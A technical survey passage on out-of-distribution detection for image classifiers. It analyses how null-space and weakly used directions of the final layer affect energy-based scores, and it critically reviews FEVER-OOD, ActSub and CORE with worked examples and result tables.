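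‖Wδ‖² = Σ σᵢ²aᵢ² ≥ σ_min² Σ aᵢ² = σ_min²‖δ‖²

where σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value. A shift of length b therefore changes the logits by at least bσ_min, and by exactly that much if it points along the weakest direction. For example, let W have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). A shift of length 5 changes the logits by 5 along the first axis, by 0.5 along the second and not at all along the third.

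If no logit changes by more than m, the energy score cannot change by more than m either. The energy score therefore changes by at most bσ_min along the weakest direction. An OOD image could lie far from all ID images in this direction and still have almost the same score as one of them.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues minimise the change in the logits because minimising the change in energy directly is hard. But the bound works in only one direction, so a large change in the logits can leave the energy score unchanged. The logits (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, are 1.41 apart, and both have an energy score of 2.313. Because the score reduces C logits to one number, such ties exist in every network with more than one class, even if W has no null space or weak directions.

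### Three changes to the network

The first remedy is an extra linear layer that reduces the d features to r before the final layer. Assuming full rank, the new final layer has r − C null directions instead of d − C, and none if r = C.

The second remedy adds λ/σ_min to the training loss. The gradient of σ_min with respect to W is uvᵀ, where v is the weakest direction and u is the unit vector along Wv. Each gradient descent step on this penalty adds a multiple of uvᵀ to W, which strengthens only the direction v. The multiple is proportional to 1/σ_min², so it is a hundred times larger at σ_min = 0.1 than at σ_min = 1.

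The third remedy penalises the condition number, σ_max/σ_min, to make the energy score respond more evenly to all directions. Training can lower this ratio by reducing the largest singular values, and in the CIFAR-100 network, training with this penalty kept all the singular values low.

A larger σ_min does not guarantee a larger separation, since the features can change too. If W doubles and every feature vector halves, σ_min doubles but the logits stay the same. This rescaling does not change the condition number. With the extra layer, both penalties apply only to the final matrix, and the weights of the layer before it can shrink to compensate.

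### Three detectors trained on synthetic outliers

Isaac-Medina and colleagues applied these remedies to three detectors that use the energy score both during training and at test time. All three generate their own outliers, so they don't need real OOD images.

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. In the FEVER-OOD experiments, VOS draws 10,000 feature vectors per class and keeps the least probable one as an outlier. The final layer converts the outlier into logits, and a small additional network, whose output is the detection score, learns to tell outliers from ID images by their energy scores. The null space matters here because VOS draws outliers in all the feature dimensions, while the loss depends only on their logits.

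A vector that is improbable for one class may be probable for another. To avoid this, *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues, 2023) fits a single distribution to the features of all classes. Its method, FFS, draws 200 samples from a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns features into Gaussian noise and back, and keeps the least likely one.

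*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which generates whole images. The method samples points at the edge of each class in the text space of the image generator Stable Diffusion and turns them into images, 1,000 per class. These images pass through the entire classifier, so their features come from the network rather than from a fitted distribution.

### Results over five runs

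The table gives results for VOS with a WideResNet-40 trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 is averaged over five OOD test sets, and all columns except the first two are percentages.

| Width r | Null directions of the final layer | FPR95, narrowing only | FPR95, with singular-value penalty | Accuracy, narrowing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no extra layer) | 118 | 33.66 | 33.19 | 94.83 |
| 96 | 86 | 31.19 | 28.22 | 94.69 |
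| 64 | 54 | 30.07 | 28.93 | 94.76 |
| 32 | 22 | 32.57 | 28.29 | 94.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 37.61 | 66.19 | 91.95 |

The best setting, r = 96 with the penalty, lowered the FPR95 from 33.66% to 28.22%. The standard deviations over the five runs were 2.21 and 4.18 points, so the drop is only about two and a half times its standard error. AUROC rose more clearly, from 92.15% to 94.78%. The penalty alone barely improved FPR95, and narrowing helped only up to a point. At r = 10, where the final layer has no null space left, VOS did worse than with no extra layer.

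The gain was smaller over repeated runs than in the preprint, which used a single random seed and reported a drop from 33.30% to 25.48%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues also tried four weights for each penalty and reported the best result, apparently judged on the test sets. They acknowledge that they found no way to choose the weight in advance.

For Dream-OOD with a ResNet-34, narrowing the 512 features to r = 100 lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 50.96% to 42.77% without any singular-value penalty. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best setting was r = 100 with the penalty, which lowered the FPR95 from 39.33% to 36.50%. About three quarters of the ImageNet-100 gain came from Textures, where the FPR95 fell by 8.4 points. It fell by 1.7 points on iNaturalist and by less than one point on the two scene datasets. NuSA also did best on Textures.

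The CIFAR-100 result for Dream-OOD should be read with caution. The published means over five runs match the preprint's single-run figures to the second decimal on every test set, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so they may come from a single run. The baseline was also weak. Du, Sun and colleagues had reported an FPR95 of 40.31% for unmodified Dream-OOD on the same five test sets, better than the 42.77% with the extra layer. On ImageNet-100 they had reported 38.76%, close to the rerun baseline, so the improvement there is more credible.

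The VOS baseline has a similar problem. Du, Wang and colleagues reported 24.87% on CIFAR-10, averaged over six test sets instead of five. The extra test set cannot explain the gap between this figure and the five-set average of 33.66%, which would fall only to 28.05% even if there were no errors on the sixth set.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues also compare FEVER-OOD with detectors that do not rely on the energy score alone. In their supplement, ViM has an FPR95 of 28.41% on CIFAR-10, practically the same as the best VOS result. ViM needs no synthetic outliers or retraining, and it leaves the null space unchanged. Its FPR95 was higher on ImageNet-100, at 61.15%, though on a somewhat less accurate network.

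### The discarded directions move one layer earlier

Let G be the matrix of the extra layer, with r rows and d columns, and let V be the new final layer, with C rows and r columns. Apart from the biases, the logits are

V(Gz) = (VG)z

The product VG has C rows and d columns, like the W it replaces. Its rank is at most C, so at least d − C directions of the features from the backbone (the network up to the extra layer) still have no effect on the logits. For the CIFAR-10 network, that means at least 118 directions at every width in the table. If V and G both have full rank, the extra layer removes 32 directions at r = 96 and the final layer removes another 86, while at r = 10 the extra layer removes all 118.

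In the earlier three-feature example, W has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and the ID image (3, 1, 0) and the OOD image (6, 4, 3) both have the logits (2, 1). If G equals this W and V is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, the final layer has no null space, and its smallest and largest singular values are equal. But G maps both images to (2, 1), so they still have the same logits.

As long as r is at least C, two linear layers can compute exactly the same functions as one. Isaac-Medina and colleagues say that r = 100 effectively eliminates the null space of the last layer. This is true of that layer, but the full map from the backbone to the logits still has a null space. They concede in the supplement that FEVER-OOD does not entirely avoid the vulnerability, but they attribute this to null directions that remain after narrowing.

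The results also do not closely follow the size of the null space. FEVER-OOD argues that the extra layer helps less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because the CIFAR-100 network starts with far fewer null directions (28 against 118). The five-run results fit this pattern for VOS, whose best gain was 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 on CIFAR-10, but not for FFS, which gained 5.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.0 on CIFAR-10.

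### Other explanations for the gains

With the extra layer, VOS and FFS make their outliers by sampling r numbers instead of d. For a rough estimate of how much this matters in VOS, suppose that the features of a class are Gaussian, and measure distances from the class mean in units of the spread in each direction. The squared distance of an ID image then averages 128 over all the dimensions, and 10 over the ten that affect the logits. The least probable of 10,000 samples has a squared distance of about 199, but on average only 10/128 of that, about 16, lies in those ten dimensions. Among ID images this quantity has a standard deviation of 4.5, so many outliers have logits that an ID image could easily have, and training with the loss pushes the detector towards opposite outputs for nearly identical logits.

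Narrowing makes the outliers more distinctive. The figure of 16 rises to about 17 at r = 96, 18 at r = 64, 23 at r = 32 and 37 at r = 10. This probably helps but cannot be the whole explanation. The change at r = 96 seems too small to account for the improvement there, and detection got worse at r = 10, where the outliers are most distinctive.

It also does not apply to Dream-OOD, whose outliers are images. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that many of these images have large null-space components. If so, narrowing may have helped by changing what the backbone learned. Gradient descent on two matrices takes a different path from gradient descent on their product, and after retraining, the differences between ID images and outliers may lie more in directions that affect the logits. That would support the information claim, that the null-space component helps to distinguish unfamiliar inputs.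 But Isaac-Medina and colleagues did not report the null-space components of any OOD images, before or after the change. They also did not test an extra layer with as many outputs as inputs, which would have separated the effect of adding a layer from that of narrowing.

FEVER-OOD reports the energy score at artificial feature vectors, at increasing distances from the mean of one CIFAR-10 class. The score necessarily stayed constant along null directions. It changed more along the weakest direction after training with the penalty, so the penalty had its intended effect within the final layer. This measurement doesn't show whether real OOD images differ from ID images along that direction. Zöngür and colleagues take the opposite approach and score the weak directions instead of removing them.

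### When the penalty did harm

On ImageNet-100, using either penalty without the extra layer raised Dream-OOD's FPR95 from 39.33% to about 65%. This network had already completed 100 epochs of ordinary classification training, and the penalty was added only for 20 further epochs. Isaac-Medina and colleagues think the penalty disturbed features that had already formed, and that the penalties help only when the final layer is new.

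Classification accuracy did not suffer, however. It was 87.76% without a penalty and 87.85% with the singular-value penalty. The weakest direction of an ordinary classifier may explain the difference. Cross-entropy and weight decay drive the rows of W towards a sum of zero, so the smallest singular value tends to belong to the direction that raises all logits equally. Raising all logits equally leaves the softmax output unchanged but shifts the energy score by the full amount. If the penalty strengthened that direction, it could have added a large and fairly arbitrary term to every image's energy score without changing any predicted class. A new final layer would be less vulnerable because it starts with random rows that do not sum to zero. The singular vectors of the pretrained network would show whether this explanation is correct, but Isaac-Medina and colleagues do not report them.

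FEVER-OOD suggests that, without a penalty, r = 10 fails because so few dimensions may not let the network represent the ID classes properly, which would also spoil the synthetic outliers. VOS's accuracy did fall, from 94.83% to 91.95%. FFS fits this explanation less well, because its accuracy at r = 10 was still 94.54% while its FPR95 rose slightly, from 34.82% to 35.75%.

With a penalty, the failure was much more severe. VOS with the singular-value penalty had an average accuracy of 58.10% with a standard deviation of 39.34 points, as would happen if two of the five runs fell to chance, 10%, and the other three stayed near 90%. FEVER-OOD argues that when the final layer has no null space, a penalty on its singular values affects every direction of the feature space and can stop the network from learning the classes. In a wider layer, training can probably raise σ_min with little effect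 on the logits of ID images, by turning a row of W towards a direction in which ID features hardly vary. At r = 10 there are no such directions, and any change to the weights alters those logits. On CIFAR-100, the condition-number penalty prevented all three detectors from converging at r = 100, where the final layer again has no null space.

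## ActSub, a score built on the directions the classifier barely uses

FEVER-OOD retrains the network so that the energy score responds more to weak directions. ActSub, by Zöngür and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and scores the features along those directions separately. It divides each feature vector into a decisive part, which largely determines the logits, and an insignificant part, which hardly affects them. The insignificant part includes the null-space component and can also include directions that W uses only weakly.

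### Where the split falls

ActSub starts from the singular value decomposition of W, which FEVER-OOD also uses:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_d, sorted by singular value, so the null directions come last. ActSub assigns the first k directions to the decisive part and the others to the insignificant part:

z_dec = Σ_{i≤k} (vᵢᵀz)vᵢ  and  z_ins = z − z_dec

In the earlier three-feature example, W has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Its strongest direction is (1, −2, 1)/√6, with a singular value of 1.73. The next is (1, 0, −1)/√2, with a singular value of 1, and the last is the null direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. The ID image (3, 1, 0) has components of 0.41, 2.12 and 2.31 along these three directions, respectively.

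Zöngür and colleagues choose k so that the average lengths of the two parts are as close as possible on training images. If all training images resembled (3, 1, 0), k = 1 would give lengths of 0.41 and 3.14, and k = 2 would give 2.16 and 2.31. The rule would choose k = 2, so the insignificant part would be exactly the null-space component.

The printed formula for this rule omits the absolute value, though the accompanying text makes clear that it is intended. Without it, the formula minimises the average of ‖z_ins‖ − ‖z_dec‖, which is lowest when every direction counts as decisive and the insignificant part is empty.

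On ResNet-50, the rule puts the null space and some of the row space into the insignificant part. The two parts have about the same average length on familiar images, so the null-space component cannot be longer on average than the row-space component. This comparison does not extend to OOD images, because the rule uses only training images.

In their supplement, Zöngür and colleagues varied the ratio of the two lengths from 1:4 to 4:1 on ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices. Detection was best when the lengths were equal. At that ratio, adding more directions to the decisive part barely changed classification accuracy on ImageNet, so the directions left out contributed little to classification.

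### The softmax-invariant direction

One direction outside the null space also has no effect on the predicted probabilities. Let **1** be the list of C ones and let p = W⁺**1**, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse. If W has full row rank, Wp = **1**, so adding αp to a feature vector raises every logit by α. In the example, p is (1, 0, −1), and adding it to (3, 1, 0) changes the logits from (2, 1) to (3, 2). The top probability remains 0.731, but the energy score rises from 2.31 to 3.31.

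In the example, p also points along the weakest direction that W uses. Zöngür and colleagues found nearly the same alignment in many trained networks, and attribute it to the loss not changing along this direction. *Neural Mechanics*, by Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), uses this property of the loss to explain why the rows of W drift towards a sum of zero. The gradient of the loss cannot change the sum of any column of W, so only weight decay acts on these sums, and it shrinks them.

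The column sums together form the sum of the rows of W, and they limit the smallest singular value:

σ_min ≤ ‖sum of the rows of W‖ / √C

As the sum of the rows approaches zero, σ_min also approaches zero, and the matching direction approaches the direction of p. A trained network therefore has at least one almost-null direction that a strict calculation of the null space would leave out.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Zöngür and colleagues found that the direction p overlapped with many of the directions in which training features vary most, especially the first. The network had evidently not reached complete neural collapse, which would rule out this overlap because the rows of W would sum to zero and training features would not vary along any null direction.

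### Two scores and their product

For the insignificant part, ActSub compares directions. It takes a random 10% of the training images, finds the N whose insignificant parts point most nearly the same way as that of the test image, and averages the cosines:

S_ins = −log(1 − average cosine similarity)

A high value indicates a familiar input. The cosines lie in a narrow range, and the logarithm spreads them out, so 0.96 and 0.98 become 3.2 and 3.9. This does not change the AUROC of S_ins alone.

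For the decisive part, ActSub applies an activation shaping method, usually SCALE, to z_dec and computes the energy score from the resulting logits. Removing the insignificant part first prevents it from affecting the result through the shaping step. With the sign set so that high values indicate familiar inputs, the final score is

ActSub = S_ins^λ · S_dec

A larger exponent λ gives the insignificant score more influence on the product. Suppose two images both have a decisive score of 10, with insignificant scores of 3.9 and 3.2. With λ = 2, which Zöngür and colleagues used for ResNet-50, the products are about 152 and 102. With λ = 0.5, their choice for MobileNetV2, the products are about 19.7 and 17.9. They chose λ on separate OOD validation images, so tuning the method requires some examples of unfamiliar inputs.

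S_ins depends on the direction of the insignificant part, not its length, so it does not measure the null-space fraction. Suppose the insignificant part has two dimensions, and a training image has coordinates (3, 1) in it. An image with (30, 10) has a cosine of 1 with the training image, although its insignificant part is ten times as long. An image with (1, 3) has a cosine of only 0.6, although the lengths are equal. Success with S_ins can therefore support the claim that the null-space component helps to identify unfamiliar inputs (the information claim), but not the claim that unfamiliar inputs have larger null-space fractions (the length claim).

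### What the insignificant part detects

Zöngür and colleagues computed the cosine score from each part of the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested it on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5. The table also includes the ordinary energy score for comparison. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, whole feature vector | 71.75 | 87.77 |
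| Cosine, decisive part | 70.18 | 76.34 |
| Cosine, insignificant part | 67.51 | 92.74 |
| Energy score | 75.89 | 89.47 |

On far-OOD images, the part the classifier barely uses was the most useful of the three, and removing it from the feature vector lowered the AUROC by more than 11 points. On near-OOD images it was the least useful, and all three cosine scores did worse than the energy score. A photograph of an unfamiliar object may have much the same colours and textures as ImageNet photographs, and differ mainly in properties the classifier was trained to use.

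The same cosine score computed from the exact null-space component reached 92.20% on far-OOD images. This is cleaner evidence that the null space carries information about OOD inputs than NuSA's 95.50% on Textures, because this score does not depend on the row-space component.

To check whether the insignificant part adds anything to the logits, one can multiply the ordinary energy score by the insignificant score, without any activation shaping. Zöngür and colleagues did so on a slightly different group of test sets:

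| Score on ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 |
| Insignificant part | 91.77 | 87.43 | 82.08 | 98.33 |
| Product of the two | 95.21 | 91.20 | 87.63 | 97.43 |
| NNGuide | 95.12 | 91.21 | 88.67 | 92.30 |

The product beat both its factors on every set except Textures, so the insignificant part added information. But NNGuide, an older method that weights the energy score by similarity to training images in the whole feature space, did about as well on the first three sets. Restricting the comparison to the insignificant part clearly helped only on Textures.

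With activation shaping, the advantage became smaller still. The full ActSub score had a far-OOD AUROC of 96.96%, and replacing the insignificant part with the whole feature vector lowered it to 96.00%. Ordinary SCALE, which has no separate cosine score, reached 96.53%. ActSub improved more on SCALE for near-OOD images, from 81.36% to 84.24%. That gain came from the decisive part, which reached 84.90% alone, so adding the insignificant score slightly reduced near-OOD performance.

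ActSub needs few training images for its comparisons. When Zöngür and colleagues replaced the 10% sample with cluster centres numbering 0.1% of the training set, or little more than one per ImageNet class, the far-OOD AUROC of the combined score fell only from 96.96% to 96.85%.

### A weaker result on MobileNetV2

On MobileNetV2, the insignificant part had an average AUROC of 76.20%, below the energy score's 84.91%. Its AUROC was 96.42% on Textures, but 73.12% on SUN, 70.43% on iNaturalist and 64.83% on Places. Combining the insignificant part with the decisive score raised the AUROC on Textures from 92.58% to 94.95% and slightly lowered it on the other three sets.

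Zöngür and colleagues do not explain the difference between the networks. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features, which leaves 280 null directions if W has full rank, compared with 1,048 in ResNet-50. Fewer unused directions may hold less information about scenes and species. But the equal-length rule can add weakly used directions in either network, so the size of the null space does not by itself determine how much information the insignificant part contains.

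The method also works on ViT-B/16, where W has no null space. For this network, Zöngür and colleagues replaced SCALE with GEN, a score based on the class probabilities. ActSub raised GEN's near-OOD AUROC from 76.30% to 78.45% and its far-OOD AUROC from 91.35% to 91.62%. The gain must come from dividing up directions that W does use. They do not report the two parts separately for this network, so it is unclear which one produced the gain.

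### Subspaces from the weights and from the variance

NuSA and ActSub choose directions by their effect on the logits, whereas ViM uses principal component analysis (PCA) to choose them by how much the training features vary along them. Zöngür and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNet-50 by computing both of ActSub's scores with four different subspaces. For the PCA versions, they treated the 512 directions with the most variance, which covered 95% of the total, as decisive and the rest as insignificant. The modified PCA version sets the variance along p to zero, which moves the softmax-invariant direction into the insignificant part. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

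| How the insignificant part is chosen | Insignificant score, near | Insignificant score, far | Decisive score, near | Decisive score, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 64.10 | 71.55 | 80.97 | 96.10 |
| PCA residual including p | 65.68 | 90.62 | 81.37 | 96.36 |
| Exact null space | 66.43 | 92.20 | 81.68 | 96.35 |
| Equal-length split of W | 67.51 | 92.74 | 84.90 | 93.58 |

On far-OOD images, the null space beat the PCA residual by more than 20 points. This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that a variance-based residual detected OOD images better than NuSA did. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the most important difference is probably the score.

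Wang and colleagues measured the length of the residual, whereas ActSub measures its direction. ID images hardly vary along the directions that make up a PCA residual, so what remains there may be little more than noise, with no consistent direction. Two ID images could have the opposite residuals (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and an OOD image could have (3, 0). Length easily separates the OOD image from the others, but cosine similarity does not. In the null space, ID images can have long components that point in similar directions, such as (5, 1) and (10, 2). If an OOD image has the component (1, 5), it is as long as (5, 1), and only its direction is unusual.

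ViM's results on the same ResNet-50 fit this explanation. ViM uses the length of the variance-based residual, and its far-OOD AUROC was 92.68%, compared with 89.47% for the energy score alone, so that length was useful on this network. Neither paper tests the explanation directly by computing both the length and the cosine score in both subspaces on one network.

Centring may also contribute. Wang and colleagues measure features from a shifted origin. If the mean ID feature lies far from that origin, most of this offset will fall inside their principal subspace. Zöngür and colleagues use the covariance, which subtracts the mean, so some of the offset can remain in their residual. Shifting the origin doesn't change the null-space component, so centring can affect only the variance-based side of the comparison. Wang and colleagues also use a larger principal subspace, with 1,000 dimensions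 compared with 512 for Zöngür and colleagues.

The networks may matter as well, since BiT and ResNet-50 differ in depth and normalisation, although their final layers have the same shape. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked many detectors on networks trained on CIFAR and similar datasets. The rankings correlated with measures of neural collapse, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70. Residual-based scores were among the best on fine-tuned vision transformers, but not on convolutional networks. The subspace that works best on one network may therefore not work best on another, even with the same score.

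#### One direction accounts for most of the gap

Moving the softmax-invariant direction into the PCA residual raised the residual's far-OOD AUROC from 71.55% to 90.62%. Zöngür and colleagues take this as evidence that a direction's effect on the output matters more than its variance. Using the null space instead added only another 1.6 points, and they do not report repeated runs or error bars for this further gain.

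Alternatively, the modified residual could recover some of the length information that the cosine normally discards. Training features vary greatly along p, so an image may have a much longer component there than in the other residual directions. The cosine then depends largely on the ratio between the two. If most ID images have a component of 10 along p and a remainder of length 1, they point close to p. An OOD image with the same component along p but a remainder of length 4 points about 22° away from p, whichever way the remainder points. This ratio compares lengths within the residual, so it would still not measure the null-space fraction.

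#### The null space hardly disturbs SCALE

The decisive scores in the table provide evidence on whether null-space components interfere with activation shaping. Removing the exact null-space component before applying SCALE changed the near-OOD AUROC only from 81.36% to 81.68%, and the far-OOD AUROC from 96.53% to 96.35%. Also removing the weakly used directions had a much larger effect, improving near-OOD detection but not far-OOD detection. On this network, the interference that ActSub removes therefore seems to come mainly from directions that do affect the logits.

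### Measuring length instead

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), uses nearly the same decomposition but measures length. Its method, ClaFR, scales each feature vector to length 1 and keeps the directions of W with the largest singular values, enough to cover about 90% of the sum of all the singular values. The score is the length of the scaled vector's projection onto those directions. This is the NuSA score with the weakest directions of the row space grouped with the null space, and a low value again indicates an OOD input. ClaFR needs no training images.

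On MobileNetV2, ClaFR did better than ActSub's insignificant score on iNaturalist (89.16% against 70.43%) but worse on Textures (88.68% against 96.42%). On a ResNet-50, ClaFR averaged 89.32% over five OOD sets, ahead of NECO's 86.99% and the energy score's 86.01%. That network was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, so its results are not directly comparable with ActSub's.

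ClaFR's AUROC was above 50% on all five sets for both networks, so OOD images tended to have a larger share of their length outside the strong directions. This supports a loose version of the length claim but does not establish the exact version, because some directions outside ClaFR's subspace affect the logits. As with NuSA, the share can also rise because the part inside the subspace is short.

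### Do unused directions behave like a random network?

Zöngür and colleagues offer two reasons why the insignificant part should detect OOD images. The first is that cross-entropy training pushes features towards the class directions, and OOD features follow the same bias, so in-distribution and OOD images look similar in the decisive part. That part's low far-OOD AUROC of 76.34% is consistent with this.

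The second reason is that the loss does not depend on the insignificant directions, so the network behaves there as it did at its random initialisation. In the slides for their talk, Zöngür and colleagues support this comparison by citing *Deep Image Prior* (2018) and *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2022), two studies in which untrained networks captured useful properties of images. A random network is not biased towards the training classes, so its features might respond to any large change in an image's appearance.

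The first step of the argument is correct for a simple case. Suppose that the last features are z = Ah, where h is the output of the earlier layers and A is a weight matrix. Write q for the class probabilities and y for the correct answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to A is

∂loss/∂A = Wᵀ(q − y)hᵀ

If v is a null direction, then vᵀWᵀ = (Wv)ᵀ = 0, so a step along this gradient does not change vᵀA, the weights that produce the component of z along v. But that component is vᵀAh, and training does change h, so the component is at best a random combination of trained features, not the output of a random network.

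Even this weaker description needs qualification. W changes during training, so a direction that is null at the end may have affected the logits earlier, and the loss would then have changed the weights that produce it. In ResNet-50, a ReLU also sits between the features and the last weights that produce them. It switches each feature on or off separately, so the changes to different features no longer cancel along v. Weight decay shrinks what remains of the weights' initial values. The gradient is small but not zero for the weakly used directions outside the null space.

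The results fit both the random-network explanation and a simpler one. The earlier layers of a trained network may detect colours, textures and shapes that the final layer does not need for its thousand classes. These features would also appear in the insignificant part, and would reveal a texture photograph more readily than an unfamiliar species. Computing the same cosine score from the features of an untrained ResNet-50 could separate the two explanations. If the result came close to 92%, training would hardly matter for the signal. Zöngür and colleagues do not report this experiment.

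## CORE, a residual taken against the predicted class alone

CORE, by Yang and colleagues, uses only the predicted class's row of W, whereas ActSub uses every row to decide which directions hardly affect the classifier's output. CORE removes the part of a feature vector that lies along the predicted class's row, then checks whether the rest points in the usual direction for that class.

### Computing the score

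Let w be the row of W for the predicted class. CORE splits the feature vector into a part along w and a residual r:

z_along = (wᵀz / ‖w‖²) w  and  r = z − z_along

In the earlier three-feature example, W has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and the ID image (3, 1, 0) has the logits (2, 1). The network predicts the first class, so w is (1, −1, 0). The part of (3, 1, 0) along w is also (1, −1, 0), which leaves a residual of (2, 2, 0).

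CORE computes the residuals of correctly classified training images and averages their directions within each class. The membership score of a new image is the cosine between its residual and the average m for its predicted class:

S_mem = cos(r, m)

A high value indicates a familiar input. Like ActSub's cosine score, it ignores length, so it can't test the length claim.

CORE then standardises the cosine and the energy score, as D-KNN does with its distances, and adds them. It standardises them because a cosine never exceeds 1, while energy scores can spread over several units. Suppose familiar images have energy scores of 12 ± 2 and cosines of 0.80 ± 0.05 (mean ± standard deviation). An image with an energy score of 13 and a cosine of 0.65 gets 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, well below the familiar average of 0. Without standardisation, its total would be 13.65, above the familiar average of 12.8, and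 CORE would miss the unusual residual. Omitting standardisation lowered CORE's average AUROC from 84.9% to 82.1%.

### Results on five networks

Yang and colleagues tested two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three trained on ImageNet, each with eight OOD sets. The table's three score columns show average AUROCs in percent. The alignment gap is the average cosine of ID images minus that of OOD images. The counts of null directions assume that W has full rank.

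| Network and training data | Null directions | Energy score | Residual alone | Sum (CORE) | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 412 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | about 0.06 |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 28 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,048 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.086 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.267 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 24 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.325 |
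| Average | | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | |

(Yang and colleagues list 640 features for the WideResNet, apparently a slip, since this design has 128.)

The sum did better than either the energy score or the residual alone on all five networks. The energy score beat the residual on both CIFAR-100 networks but lost to it on all three ImageNet networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 networks have too few features for a clean estimate of the residual. But among the ImageNet networks, the residual's lead was smallest on ResNet-50, which has by far the most features.

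CORE had the highest overall average of the 17 methods in the comparison. MDS++, a Mahalanobis distance on feature vectors scaled to equal length, came second at 83.6%. In the ImageNet tests, every method that needs training images had only about 13 per class. This reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC on ViT-B/16 to 44.8%, from 77.8% with the full training set. With the full set, CORE gained less than one point and still led on the ImageNet networks, averaging 87.9% against 86.3% for MDS++.

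Much of CORE's gain on ResNet-50 came from ImageNet-O, a set of images that fool detectors, where CORE reached 92.9% and the energy score 75.0%. When ImageNet-O is excluded, CORE's lead over the energy score falls from 4.7 points to 2.7, and SCALE moves ahead of CORE on the remaining seven sets, 87.3% to 85.8%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker on classes that closely resemble the training classes, because inputs from both have residuals that point in much the same directions. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the residual lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 79.2% to 77.4%. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, it lowered the AUROC from 70.3% to 67.6% on ResNet-50 and from 71.5% to 70.1% on ViT-B/16. They consider the weakness inherent in comparing inputs with class averages, but on Swin-B adding the residual raised the AUROC for SSB-hard from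 79.1% to 83.1%, so the weakness must depend on the network too.

The two transformers have larger gaps, but a larger gap does not always mean better detection. ViT-B/16 has three times the gap of ResNet-50 but a lower AUROC for the residual, because AUROC also depends on how widely the cosines vary. If both groups of cosines were normally distributed, a gap of 0.086 with a standard deviation of 0.06 in each group would give an AUROC of 84%, and a gap of 0.267 with a standard deviation of 0.20 would give 83%.

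### Orthogonal to one row or to all of them

CORE's residual is only guaranteed to be perpendicular to the predicted class's row of W, so it contributes nothing to the winning logit but can change all the others. Yang and colleagues describe the residual as something the classifier discards, and its signal as invisible to logit-based methods, but that description fits the null-space component, which is perpendicular to every row of W.

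In the example, the residual (2, 2, 0) has a dot product of 0 with the first row and 2 with the second. The second logit is 1 because the residual contributes 2 and the part along w contributes −1. Since w itself lies in the row space, the residual always contains the whole null-space component, plus whatever part of the row space is perpendicular to w:

r = z_other + z_null

Here z_null is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) and z_other is (2/3, 2/3, −4/3). The next table changes each in turn, keeps the part along w fixed, and assumes that the class average points along (2, 2, 0).

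| Feature vector | What changed | Logits | Top probability | Energy score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | nothing | (2, 1) | 0.731 | 2.31 | 1 |
| (6, 4, 3) | z_null | (2, 1) | 0.731 | 2.31 | 0.92 |
| (2.5, 0.5, 1) | z_other | (2, −0.5) | 0.924 | 2.08 | 0.90 |

Both changes lower CORE's cosine by a similar amount. The first leaves the logits unchanged. The second lowers the other class's logit by 1.5, which makes the network more confident and reduces the energy score. Either kind of change could produce a low cosine on a real image.

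ViT-B/16 has no null space, so its residual consists entirely of z_other. Its features can be recovered from the logits, as z = W⁺(logits − b), and CORE's cosine can be computed from the result. The signal that raised this network's AUROC from 79.3% to 84.3% was therefore already in the logits. The energy score loses it by condensing 1,000 logits into one number. Swin-B, where the residual did best, has 24 null directions among the 1,023 dimensions available to each residual.

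The same distinction weakens the argument that the two scores complement each other. Yang and colleagues reason that the signals come from perpendicular subspaces and should therefore fail on different images. But the energy score uses every logit, so it depends on both z_other and the part along w. Perpendicular components can also be strongly correlated. For example, two features on perpendicular axes could always have equal values, and each would then predict the other exactly.

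The measured correlations are better evidence. Among ID images, the correlation between the two scores was below 0.1 on ResNet-18 and both transformers, 0.32 on ResNet-50 and 0.49 on the WideResNet. But low correlation doesn't fully explain the benefit of combining the scores, because the WideResNet had the highest correlation and still gained the most, 3.6 points over the better of its two scores.

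### How much of the residual depends on the class

CORE's results show that familiar images have a characteristic direction outside the predicted class's row. Yang and colleagues regard this direction as specific to each class and attribute it to neural collapse. However, complete collapse would give every class the same residual, because subtracting the part along the predicted class's row would leave only the global mean μ_G, provided that μ_G is perpendicular to the rows. The result from *EPA* implies that it is when the classes are balanced and the biases are equal. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) states a similar theorem.

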